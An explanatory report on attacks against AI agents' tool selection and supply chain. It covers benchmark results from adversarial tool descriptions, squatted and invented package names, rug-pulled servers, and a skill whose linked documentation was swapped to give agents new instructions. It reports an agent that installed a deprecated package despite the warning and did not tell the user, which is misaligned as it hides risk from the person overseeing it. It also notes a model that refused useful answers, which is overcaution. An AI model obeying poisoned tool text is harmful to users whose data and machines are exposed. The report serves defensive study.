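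LLMCert-T has five versions of this contest, which Yeon and colleagues call specifications. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the selector and Gemma 3 4B writing the attacker's tools.

| Specification | What the attacker adds | What the agent must do in every round | Upper bound on pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor selection | Tools that sound better than the right one but don't do the job | Pick a tool that does the job | 0.20 |
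| Top-N saturation | Near-copies meant to crowd the right tool off the slate | Pick a suitable tool, which must still be on the slate | 0.20 |
| Privilege escalation | Copies that ask for administrator rights | Pick a suitable tool that stays within the user's rights | 0.65 |
| Abstention trigger | Tools whose descriptions prompt the model to refuse | Pick a suitable tool if the slate has one | 0.73 |
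| Intent shifting | Tools for a related but different job | Pick a tool for the original job | 0.75 |

### From 1,000 trials to an upper bound

Each trial gives a pass or a fail, so 1,000 trials work like 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the distractor test, about 180 trials passed. The best estimate of the pass rate is then 0.18, but a somewhat better agent might have had bad luck. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, finds how high the true rate could be before a result this poor became too unlikely. For s passes in n trials and a 5% tolerance, the upper bound p is the value that solves

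Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to s.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from n, and the left side is the chance of seeing s passes or fewer. The bound equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s. With 180 passes in 1,000 trials, the parameters are 181 and 820, and the bound is 0.201. As a rough check, this distribution has a mean of 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.012, and 0.181 + 1.645 × 0.012 is also about 0.201.

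The agent's results look worse after accounting for the judge's mistakes. When Yeon and colleagues assumed the judge had wrongly passed as many trials as the human review suggested, the bound fell to 0.18 for distractors and 0.15 for saturation.

An upper bound is the right limit for exposing a weakness. If an agent passes at most 20% of trials against this attacker, there is no guarantee that it would do better against the best attacker with the same access, who could always use the same tools. A lower bound doesn't carry over, because an agent that passes at least 60% of trials here might do far worse against a cleverer attacker. The blog post describes an earlier version of LLMCert-T that reported lower bounds, some near zero, and a clean accuracy of about 0.92. Those figures are not comparable with the current ones.

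### Where the agents failed

With no attacker, the four selectors in the main tests picked a suitable tool for 71% to 77% of requests. Yeon and colleagues also let each of the four models write the attacker's tools, which made 16 pairings. Distractors and saturation did severe damage in all of them. The effect of privilege escalation varied much more. Its bound was only about 0.1 below clean accuracy for Llama against Gemma, but the average gap across all pairings was about 0.3. Refusal triggers and shifted intent had little effect.

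The results for distractors and shifted intent differed. The agents seldom took a tool that openly did a different job, but they often took one that falsely claimed to do the right job better. In one trial, the user wanted to book a meeting room, and the agent chose TimeBridge Pro, which was described as official, verified and enterprise-grade but was an empty stub that booked nothing.

Both stages of selection, building the slate and choosing from it, contributed to the failures. In the saturation test, the right tool was missing from the slate in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. To separate the stages, Yeon and colleagues put a correct tool on every slate in the distractor test. The bound rose only from 0.20 to 0.43, so the selector still failed in more than half the trials when a correct tool was available.

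It is unclear how five tools could displace the right one so often. According to the method, each new batch replaces the last, so the attacker can fill at most five of the ten places. The right tool should drop out only if it ranked sixth or lower among the honest tools. Yet in one published example, a request for the weather in Berlin, near-copies fill all ten places by the fifth round. That could happen if earlier batches stayed in the pool. The attacker would then have up to 50 tools by the tenth round, and the ten-round results would describe a much larger attack.

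The bounds also depend on settings that a registry or client can control. The distractor bound was 0.39 with one added tool per round instead of five, and 0.09 with ten. A retriever that matched words instead of meanings halved the bound to 0.10. On a second pool of tools, lengthening the slate from five tools to 15 raised the saturation bound from 0.08 to 0.28. But it lowered the distractor bound from 0.23 to 0.17, perhaps because the longer slate let more of the attacker's tools through.

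### What a bound of 0.20 means

Unlike clean accuracy, which covers a single choice, the bound covers ten, and one mistake fails the whole trial. The bound therefore does not mean that agents pick a bad tool four times in five. After one round, the distractor bound was 0.50. Some failures also have nothing to do with the attacker, since Llama picks an unsuitable tool for 23% of requests without an attack.

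Failures cluster in certain requests, where the attacker succeeds quickly, and are rare in others. If each round were an independent test with a pass rate of 0.50, the chance of passing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, but the actual rate was about 0.18. About half of all trials failed in the first round. The bound after five rounds was 0.30, so only about 12% of the remaining trials failed per round in rounds two to five, and about 10% per round in the last five.

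Ordinary mistakes cluster as well. If Llama's 23% error rate applied independently to each choice, only about 7% of trials would get through ten rounds without an error, even with no attacker. In the intent-shifting test, about 72% did. Having ten chances to make a mistake therefore does not fully explain the collapse under distractors.

Yeon and colleagues let the agent try again after a wrong choice in a one-round test, with simulated feedback such as an error or an irrelevant result. If the attempts were independent, one retry would have raised the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.75, but the bound on the pass rate rose only to 0.57, or to 0.63 if the client first removed the failed tool. Two retries with feedback raised the bound to 0.70. Retrying can fix a failure such as an incomplete booking, but it can't undo harm the first tool has already done, such as stealing a password.

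The attacker in LLMCert-T can watch the agent's choice on the request it is targeting, whereas a real publisher usually sees only the calls its own tool receives. But a publisher can first refine its tool against another model. When Yeon and colleagues refined tools against one open model and then showed them once to another, the bounds were between 0.32 and 0.39. That is lower than the 0.50 for unrefined tools against Llama, so much of the benefit of refinement seems to carry over between models.

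None of these figures measures the risk to an ordinary user, which also depends on how often someone plants a tool aimed at that user's requests. LLMCert-T assumes an attacker has already planted one.

### Five mitigations

Yeon and colleagues tested five mitigations on the two hardest specifications. The defended retriever removes near-copies and converts look-alike letters to standard ones, and the anomaly monitor flags suspicious words. StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that teach a model to ignore instructions in outside text. The perplexity filter removes unnatural text. They tested each mitigation first against an attacker who didn't know about it, then against one who wrote tools to get around it.

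| Mitigation | Attacker unaware, distractors | Attacker unaware, saturation | Attacker aware, distractors | Attacker aware, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| SecAlign | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| StruQ | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Anomaly monitor | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Defended retriever | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

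The defended retriever seems to help against saturation, but most of the gain disappears when the attacker knows about the defense. The perplexity filter also loses most of its gain against an informed attacker. Two sets of 1,000 trials can differ by about 0.03 by chance, so most of the gains that remain against an informed attacker are too small to distinguish from chance. SecAlign did best, but the agent still failed in about three quarters of the trials.

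These results are a good reason to distrust any defence tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. They don't rule out better defences at the selection step, and they don't cover measures outside it, such as limits on what a chosen tool can do. Adding more agents was not a reliable defence either. In the distractor test, four agents working together through the AutoGen framework reached a bound of 0.27, but four using LangGraph reached only 0.08.

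### Stronger models

The four selectors in the main tests were open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the models behind most commercial agents. Yeon and colleagues also tested one larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only with tools refined against other models. Its bounds were between 0.40 and 0.55, better than those of the small models but still poor.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) provides the closest comparison, testing eight models on the same 120 tasks. The study planted look-alikes among the real tools. Each look-alike was wrong for one specific reason, such as outdated data or a required key that the agent didn't have. Averaged over tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, the selector in most of LLMCert-T's detailed results, sent 38% of its calls to look-alikes, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1, 18%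 for GPT-5.2, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Inflated claims worked best on the commercial models. On average, these models chose a look-alike tool with inflated claims in 22% of the tasks that included one, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%. This is consistent with LLMCert-T's result for distractors. The planted tools never changed in response to the agent's choices, so Opus's 1% is evidence that it resists fixed attacks but does not show how it would do against an attacker who adapts.

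Other tests are much less reassuring about recent models. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), which measures whether an attacker can get an agent to choose a particular software package, Claude Opus 5 called the attacker's package in 43 of 72 trials and GPT-5.5 in none. But in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), where planted web sources recommended skills that did not exist, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. Sonnet may have scored well partly because it is too cautious, since in a related test it also refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases without an attack.

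A small change to an attack can change which model is most vulnerable. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, gave agents a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to call it before a legitimate step. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs on GPT-5.4, 62% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers placed the instruction inside about 1,200 words of text about compliance, the rate fell to 35% on GPT-5.4 and to zero on Opus, but rose to 72% on Gemini.

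Newer models still have tool preferences that have little to do with quality. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with extended reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, every model chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time. A test that always lists the attacker's tool first could therefore count this preference as a successful attack. Parameter names also mattered. Changing an email tool's "to" parameter to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices from an expected half to 10% or less.

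A specific request overrode the order of the list: when the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time. With such requests, models are unlikely to choose an unsuitable tool whose publisher describes it honestly, but a dishonest publisher can add the field to its tool's parameter list.

Stronger models seem less likely to choose a tool with more privilege than the task needs, though size alone doesn't explain the difference. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.5% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 5.7%, compared with 38.4% for the very large Qwen3.5-397B. Stating each tool's privilege class and cost in its description cut the rate by half for Qwen3.5 and by more than half for GPT-5.2. In an open registry, someone other than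 the publisher would have to assign these labels, because a hostile publisher would have an incentive to understate both.

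## Impostor tools, name collisions and abandoned packages

An agent can choose well between tool descriptions and still run the wrong code, because a tool's name may not lead to the publisher the user has in mind. To install a tool, the user or the client sends a name to a registry, which returns whatever the current holder of that name has published. Security researchers call it squatting when someone registers a name that people or agents are likely to mistake for another publisher's, or expect that publisher to own. Mix-ups can also happen without squatting, for example when a model remembers a package that its publisher has since abandoned.

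### Lookalike names

The simplest impostor tools have misspelled names. In early 2026 the firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists "clawhubb" and "cllawhub" among their names. A spelling check against known names would catch these but would miss "youtube-summarize", also on the list, because it describes a job and doesn't imitate a particular product's name.

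Developers have no agreed way to name MCP servers. They usually add "-mcp", "mcp-" or "-mcp-server" to the name of the product the server is for. A user who wants the server for a product called Acme could reasonably try acme-mcp, mcp-acme or acme-mcp-server, and each may belong to a different publisher. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, call the abuse of this ambiguity affix-squatting.

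Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes that link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store the code themselves. npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages and has no category for MCP servers, so Li and Gao searched for packages with the keyword "mcp" and kept those that depended on an MCP development kit. The total counts some servers more than once because several links led to the same code.

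On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, or about 329, the packages had different maintainers. Li and Gao don't report that any of these packages was malicious, and two honest developers may well write servers for the same product. But because similar names from different maintainers are so common, they aren't a sign that something is wrong, and an impostor can blend in.

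An attacker can also imitate the publisher. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the secure browser vendor Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. One account's name differed by a single character from an established developer's, and its profile closely copied that developer's. Island found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public registries, and some registries had copied the attacker's installation instructions onto their own pages. A second listing therefore doesn't confirm the first, since both may come from the same text.

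The cloned skills that TechRadar described also used lookalike names. Zenity Labs found them on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The 1.7 million downloads of one family are installs, not individual users. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had installed one still has to delete it by hand.

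### Official-looking prefixes

Registries can reduce this confusion with scopes, prefixes that identify the publishing organisation. On npm, only people authorised by an organisation can publish under its scope, so a package whose name starts with @anthropic-ai/ comes from Anthropic's account. ClawHub has the same rule on paper. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* requires a plugin named @example-org/example-plugin to come from the owner example-org.

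In June 2026, Manifold Security found that ClawHub didn't enforce this rule consistently. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the registry's 1,508 plugins had a scope. Unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins under @openclaw and @clawhub, the scopes of the assistant and the registry. All 23 could run code, and names such as @openclaw/security-gate made them sound like parts of the product.

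Manifold read the code of all 23 plugins and found nothing malicious, so this was an exploitable weakness, not a known attack. ClawHub's scanner had marked 17 of them as clean, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. The scanner may have been right about the code, but it didn't check who owned the names. ClawHub hid the plugins within two days of Manifold's report and set up a process for disputed names, which starts only after someone notices an impostor and files a claim. Claimants can offer evidence such as control of a web domain or of the same scope on another registry, and staff can then transfer the name or hide the listing.

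Even a strictly enforced scope doesn't stop an attacker from registering a different, plausible-looking one. In August 2025, someone published a trojan version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on npm under the scope @chatgptclaude_club. It contained all the real program's files plus three that stole login details and conversations. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) adds that npm doesn't check the GitHub link a publisher enters for a package. A fake can therefore display a link to the real project, which many users mistake for verification by npm.

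### One tool name on two servers

Names can also collide after installation, for example when a user connects two servers that both offer a tool called send_email. Clients usually tell such tools apart by prefixing each tool's name with its server's name. Li and Gao tested whether this works in Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They ran each combination of client and model five times, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro where the client supported them.

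Cursor failed the test. In one run, the user asked it to send an email saying "hola" while two connected servers, email-mcp-server and mcp-tools, each offered a tool called send_email. In the log, the model picked the version from mcp-tools, but the reply came from email-mcp-server because Cursor had ignored the server's name and run the first send_email on its list. The list follows the order of the user's configuration file.

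In this case the model chose the right tool but the client ran a different one, so a more careful model would not have helped. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would need the hostile server to be listed above the honest one in the configuration file, which the attacker doesn't normally control. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue, and may have fixed it since 2025. Li and Gao did not report the same fault in the other three clients.

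All four clients had a related weakness. After the user removed a server, the model could still call one of that server's tools from the conversation history, and the client tried to run it. These calls failed because the tool was gone. A client could prevent both problems by checking the server and tool names against its current list before every call.

### The "improved" copy

Some attackers openly present their tools as improved copies of popular ones. In late July 2026, a GitHub account published "improved" versions of popular skills for Claude Code, including ponytail, which makes the agent write as little code as possible. According to Clubic, the copies worked like the originals but also contained a hidden Windows program that installed password-stealing malware.

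The security firm AIR, which named the campaign TrojanPony, counted 487 malicious repositories on GitHub as of November 26. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) lists 413 copies of the fake skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 that belonged to an honest developer, and three fake AI desktop apps. The original account has disappeared, but the copies remain. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that three fake skills accounted for 277 of the 413 copies.

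These numbers don't measure how many people installed the malware. The repository count is also a poor guide to how hard the attacker worked, because copying a repository takes almost no effort. Clubic reports that 50 automated accounts copied the fake game in seven minutes.

To attract users, the attacker got five of the fakes onto GitHub's list of trending projects. Together they had 2,482 stars, which are public bookmarks that people often read as a sign of quality. AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of the stars, and one fake rose from 175 stars to 567 in a week. On November 29, skills.sh still listed a copy of the fake ponytail and showed it as having passed three security audits.

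### Names that models invent

When asked for code, language models sometimes write install commands for packages that don't exist. The installation usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, a developer or agent that runs the command installs the attacker's code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the most recent measurement of invented package names. In April 2026, Churilov gave each of five models nearly 40,000 programming questions from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues. In November, Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no package by that name existed when the model wrote it.

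| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

Churilov dates these models to between October 2025 and March 2026, so the leading laboratories have released newer ones since. In the 2024 study, the rate averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in this group, DeepSeek V3.2, does about as well as the commercial ones, but the best rate is still no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6% in 2024. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

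All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package's name. Few attackers seem to have done this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 others, so the total number of malicious packages is unknown. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

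Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which didn't noticeably increase registrations. But the test was too small to be conclusive, because it could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

These rates describe models answering from memory. An agent that looks up each name in the registry would notice that an invented package doesn't exist, unless an attacker had already registered it. The rates are also for ordinary software packages, and models may invent the names of MCP servers or skills more or less often.

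An invented package name can also get into a skill, where every agent that loads the skill will read it. longform.social describes a collection of model-written skills that included one such name, react-codeshift. The name spread to 237 GitHub repositories. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered it on npm.

### Abandoned packages and accounts

A model can also suggest a tool name that was correct when the model was trained but is now out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports a November 2026 study in which Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions and named this pattern MCPhantom. In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent apparently took the name of a deprecated MCP server from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name.

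The sample included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% figure describes only where the old names came from. The study did not estimate how often agents install outdated servers. The pattern appeared in several coding agents and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

In one example, a developer asked for "a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent chose an old one that Anthropic had published as a reference and archived in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in Anthropic's archived servers. The worst, in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, could allow an attacker to run any command on the user's machine through a prompt injection. The maintainers do not plan to fix them. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use these flaws.

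The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Many of these downloads probably came from existing installations and automated systems, so we can't tell from this figure how many agents newly chose the packages. Deprecation warnings may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up a package on npm, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. npm lets owners withdraw a package only if it has few downloads, a single owner and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week, so it didn't meet these conditions.

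A stranger may also be able to take over an abandoned account. A repository's address on GitHub includes the owner's account name. When a developer renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so links in registries keep working. But anyone can then register the old name. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the old server, GitHub ends the redirect and the registry's link leads to the stranger's code. Li and Gao call this redirection hijacking.

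Li and Gao took the account names from working links and checked which no longer existed on GitHub. They found 304 servers exposed to redirection hijacking. Another 212 listings had dead links to deleted accounts, whose names GitHub releases after 90 days. Together these make up about 1% of the listings in the four indexes. Li and Gao did not register any of the accounts to confirm that the attack works, and some of the deleted ones may still have been in the 90-day waiting period. In 139 cases, the developer had listed the server again under the new account name, so the registry showed two entries for the same server, and a stranger could take over the older one.

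### What the agent could have checked

Public information would have exposed most of these mix-ups, but the useful check differs from case to case, and looking at popularity helps in only some.

| How the wrong tool gets in | What could expose it | Would popularity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name or publisher | The link to the tool on the product's own website | Often, if the agent also finds the original |
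| Squatted scope | The account that owns the listing | Not reliably; an official-looking name attracts users |
| Same tool name on two servers | The server's identity, checked by the client at each call | No |
| "Improved" copy | The original author's repository, and the files in the copy | No, if the attacker buys stars |
| Invented name | The package's age and its publisher's history | Sometimes, as new packages have few downloads |
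| Deprecated package | The deprecation notice or archive status | No, as old packages keep their high counts |
| Re-registered account | An account creation date later than the listing | Perhaps, as the new repository starts with no stars |

Popularity is most useful for comparing a suspected copy with its original, since the copy's numbers alone could seem reasonable for a new tool. Island found a fake version of a well-known skill collection that had 63 stars, while the original had more than 67,000. The trojan copy of Claude Code had 435 downloads by the time npm removed it, while the real package had more than five million a week.

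Some agents don't seem to apply even a low popularity threshold. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both recommended a malicious repository that had five stars. Claude Code did better in a test with a different skill. In one run it recommended a legitimate version but also passed on the installation instructions for a malicious one. In other runs it recognised the malicious repository and refused to recommend it. Island reports too few examples to rank the models.

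A stricter threshold would encourage attackers to inflate their numbers, which was once easy on ClawHub. *Hijacking trust*, by the security firm Silverfort, describes a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. Silverfort's researchers published a test skill that collected only usernames and domain names, then used the flaw to put it first in its category. Over six days the skill ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, it chose theirs, citing its high score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. Silverfort didn't measure how often people would have run the skill without the false count. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of the report in March 2026.

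A new tool can also look popular because of the repository that hosts it. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a harmless test in which AIR submitted a skill to a repository that already held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. Those stars reflected interest in the whole collection, but they made the new skill look trusted. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents. It had also paid for an Instagram advertisement, so that reach can't be attributed to the stars alone.

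A repository owner's identity is harder to fake than a star count, but an attacker who steals the owner's access can publish under that identity. The TrojanPony attacker used one developer's stolen access token to put malware into 20 of that developer's repositories, including one with 3,300 stars. Each repository's name, owner and address were genuine.

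## Tools that change after they are approved

An agent may call a tool for months after a single approval by the person who installed the server, a company's reviewer or a registry's scanner. That approval is based on the tool as it was when it was checked, but the client goes on accepting whatever the tool's name points to. Drift is any change in what a listed tool offers, runs or connects to while its name stays the same. A rug pull is deliberate drift, in which someone makes a tool harmful after users have approved a harmless version.

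A flaw in the client can make it easier for attackers to change a tool after it is approved. BeyondMachines' *Cursor IDE vulnerability enables persistent code execution through AI plugin trust bypass* describes MCPoison, a flaw in the Cursor code editor that let attackers bypass its trust check with a poisoned MCP configuration file and run code persistently. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. Clients without such a flaw still have the problem, because much of what determines a tool's behaviour is stored where the client doesn't check.

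### What can change

Users often treat the version number as a record of changes, but many changes don't affect it.

| Layer | How it can change | Does the version number have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The publisher rewrites the metadata | Yes for an installed package, no for a remote service |
| Code | The publisher adds or alters a line | Yes for an installed package, no for a remote service |
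| Dependencies | Another developer releases a new version of a package inside the tool | No |
| Remote address | The publisher points the listing at a different host | Usually, but installed clients get no notice |
| Linked instructions | Someone edits a web page that a skill tells the agent to read | No |
| Owner | Someone else gains control of the publisher's account | No |

A remote service gives the user the least protection because its publisher can change both the code and the metadata between calls. The user can keep an old copy of a local package, but that copy may still load new dependencies or send the agent to a page that has changed.

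### New code under an old name

The best-known rug pull is postmark-mcp, a server for sending email through the Postmark service. An independent developer published it on npm, separately from a project of the same name by a Postmark employee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi Security reported in September 2025 that after fifteen clean versions, version 1.0.16 began copying every email to a server linked to the developer. The emails still reached their recipients, so the tool appeared to work normally.

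A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept leaking email.

The number of victims is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reports Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations and explains it as about 20% of 15,000 users, but that would be 3,000. The 15,000 is probably an error, because the article also says the package had 1,500 weekly downloads, and 20% of 1,500 is 300. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many organisations were affected.

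An attacker can make a tool malicious soon after releasing a harmless version. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes an extension, or add-on, for code editors that was harmless when it appeared on October 31, 2025. The next day, its publisher released an update that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The extension had 14,000 downloads by then, though the researcher who reported it thinks the attacker probably inflated that number to make the extension rank higher in search results.

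Attackers can also exploit another developer's reputation. On January 30, 2026, attackers published malicious updates to four extensions by one established developer. They had obtained the developer's publishing credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Supply Chain Attack Used Compromised Dev Account to Spread GlassWorm* (2026). The four extensions had over 22,000 downloads in total, and some were more than two years old. The same campaign had previously relied on lookalike names, which a careful user could have noticed, but these updates came under the extensions' real names and from their real publisher's account.

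Even a comparison of program files can miss a malicious release. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, examined an unauthorised version of its command-line program and found that the main program file was identical to the previous release's. The only changes were a new version number and a script that installed another program, OpenClaw, during setup. OpenClaw is legitimate, so the damage was small, but an attacker could have used the same script to install malware.

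### The tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension to at most 5,000 users. According to CNA, Cursor said that the modified version was served from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic did not develop it.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes a tampered extension that looked and worked like the real one. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user did anything. It installed a key that would let the attacker log in to the machine remotely, then tried to open a connection for that login. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys.

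The remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the necessary service. The extension still planted the key and sent out the information. Uninstalling it wasn't enough to clean a machine, because the malware had left separate scripts that kept running.

Early accounts disagreed about where users got the malicious version. Phorion, the security firm that found it, first said it came from Open VSX, a public registry that many code editors use. OpenSourceMalware said the same, and COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu* repeated its claim. Cursor said the source was its own marketplace, and a researcher at Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX had been compromised.

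The evidence favours Cursor's account. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, Phorion corrected its report on October 31 to name Cursor's marketplace and list a second malicious version, 2.1.312. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), which checked the early claims against registry records, also names Cursor's marketplace. Cursor had no obvious reason to take the blame for another registry's failure. The confusion may have arisen because editors like Cursor can't use Microsoft's extension store and commonly rely on Open VSX.

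Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been breached, and Microsoft found no malicious copy in its store or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The security firm StepSecurity did not know whether the attacker had used stolen credentials or some other method to get the malicious extension into Cursor's marketplace, according to Infobae's *Hasta 5.000 usuarios de Cursor instalaron una versión falsa de Claude Code* (2026).

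Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the listing was Anthropic's own. Users who had approved the extension when it was safe could also receive the malicious version through automatic updates, without approving it again.

### Instructions behind a link

A skill can become dangerous without a change to any of its files. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill. Its stated purpose was to build a landing page for a brand, using a real Google design tool. It instructed the agent to follow the tool's online documentation, install anything missing, and not trouble the user with technical details.

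Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that an honest author could have written all of this. Documentation for a new tool changes often, so it makes sense for an agent to consult the latest version. The deception was in the documentation's address, which led to a site that AIR controlled instead of to Google's.

AIR replaced the content of the site the skill linked to after the skill had passed review. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA had marked the skill as safe, according to The Next Web, and it contained no malicious code. An agent that later opened the link received AIR's new instructions, which in this test were only to collect the user's email address.

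Pinning (fixing a tool's exact version or content) would not have stopped this attack if it covered only the skill's own files. A reviewer could have noticed that the web address didn't belong to Google, but would have had no such warning if the link had pointed to a legitimate site that an attacker later took over. AIR sells security products and reported the results itself, but Hoppe confirmed the mechanism by reading the skill, which was still in a public repository in September.

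### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

The network security company Corelight found that a server its own staff thought they had pinned was still changing. The configuration named one exact release and didn't change for five weeks, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in that time, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

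The program that launched the server caused this by ignoring the server developers' lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and a hash, or short fingerprint, of its contents. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it requested the newest packages from the Python registry PyPI that met the server's general requirements. The configuration therefore fixed the server's own code but not the code of the packages it depended on.

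A malicious package could have reached 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, because the servers on that workstation connected to them. Corelight didn't report that any of the new packages was malicious.

The problem seems common, but the evidence is limited. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either on every launch or on each installation or image build. The sample was small, and Corelight did not choose it at random. James Lagermann, who led the work, said that every administrator he had asked used at least one such server, but didn't say how many he had asked.

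Corelight then tested a stricter method on five servers. It fixed each server's code to an exact commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed the packages once from a lock file, launched the servers directly, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and their package lists never changed.

Freezing a server also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were important for security. Someone has to check frozen packages for newly discovered flaws and update them when necessary. Lagermann does a nightly check of the servers he maintains.

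### The chance of catching a bad release

Corelight's launcher had kept 19 builds of the same server release, about one every two days. Researchers can use this to estimate how often such a server would pick up a malicious package that was available only briefly.

Suppose the launcher rebuilds the environment once in every 48-hour cycle, at a random time. If a bad release is live for h hours during a cycle, the chance that the rebuild falls within those hours is

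h / 48.

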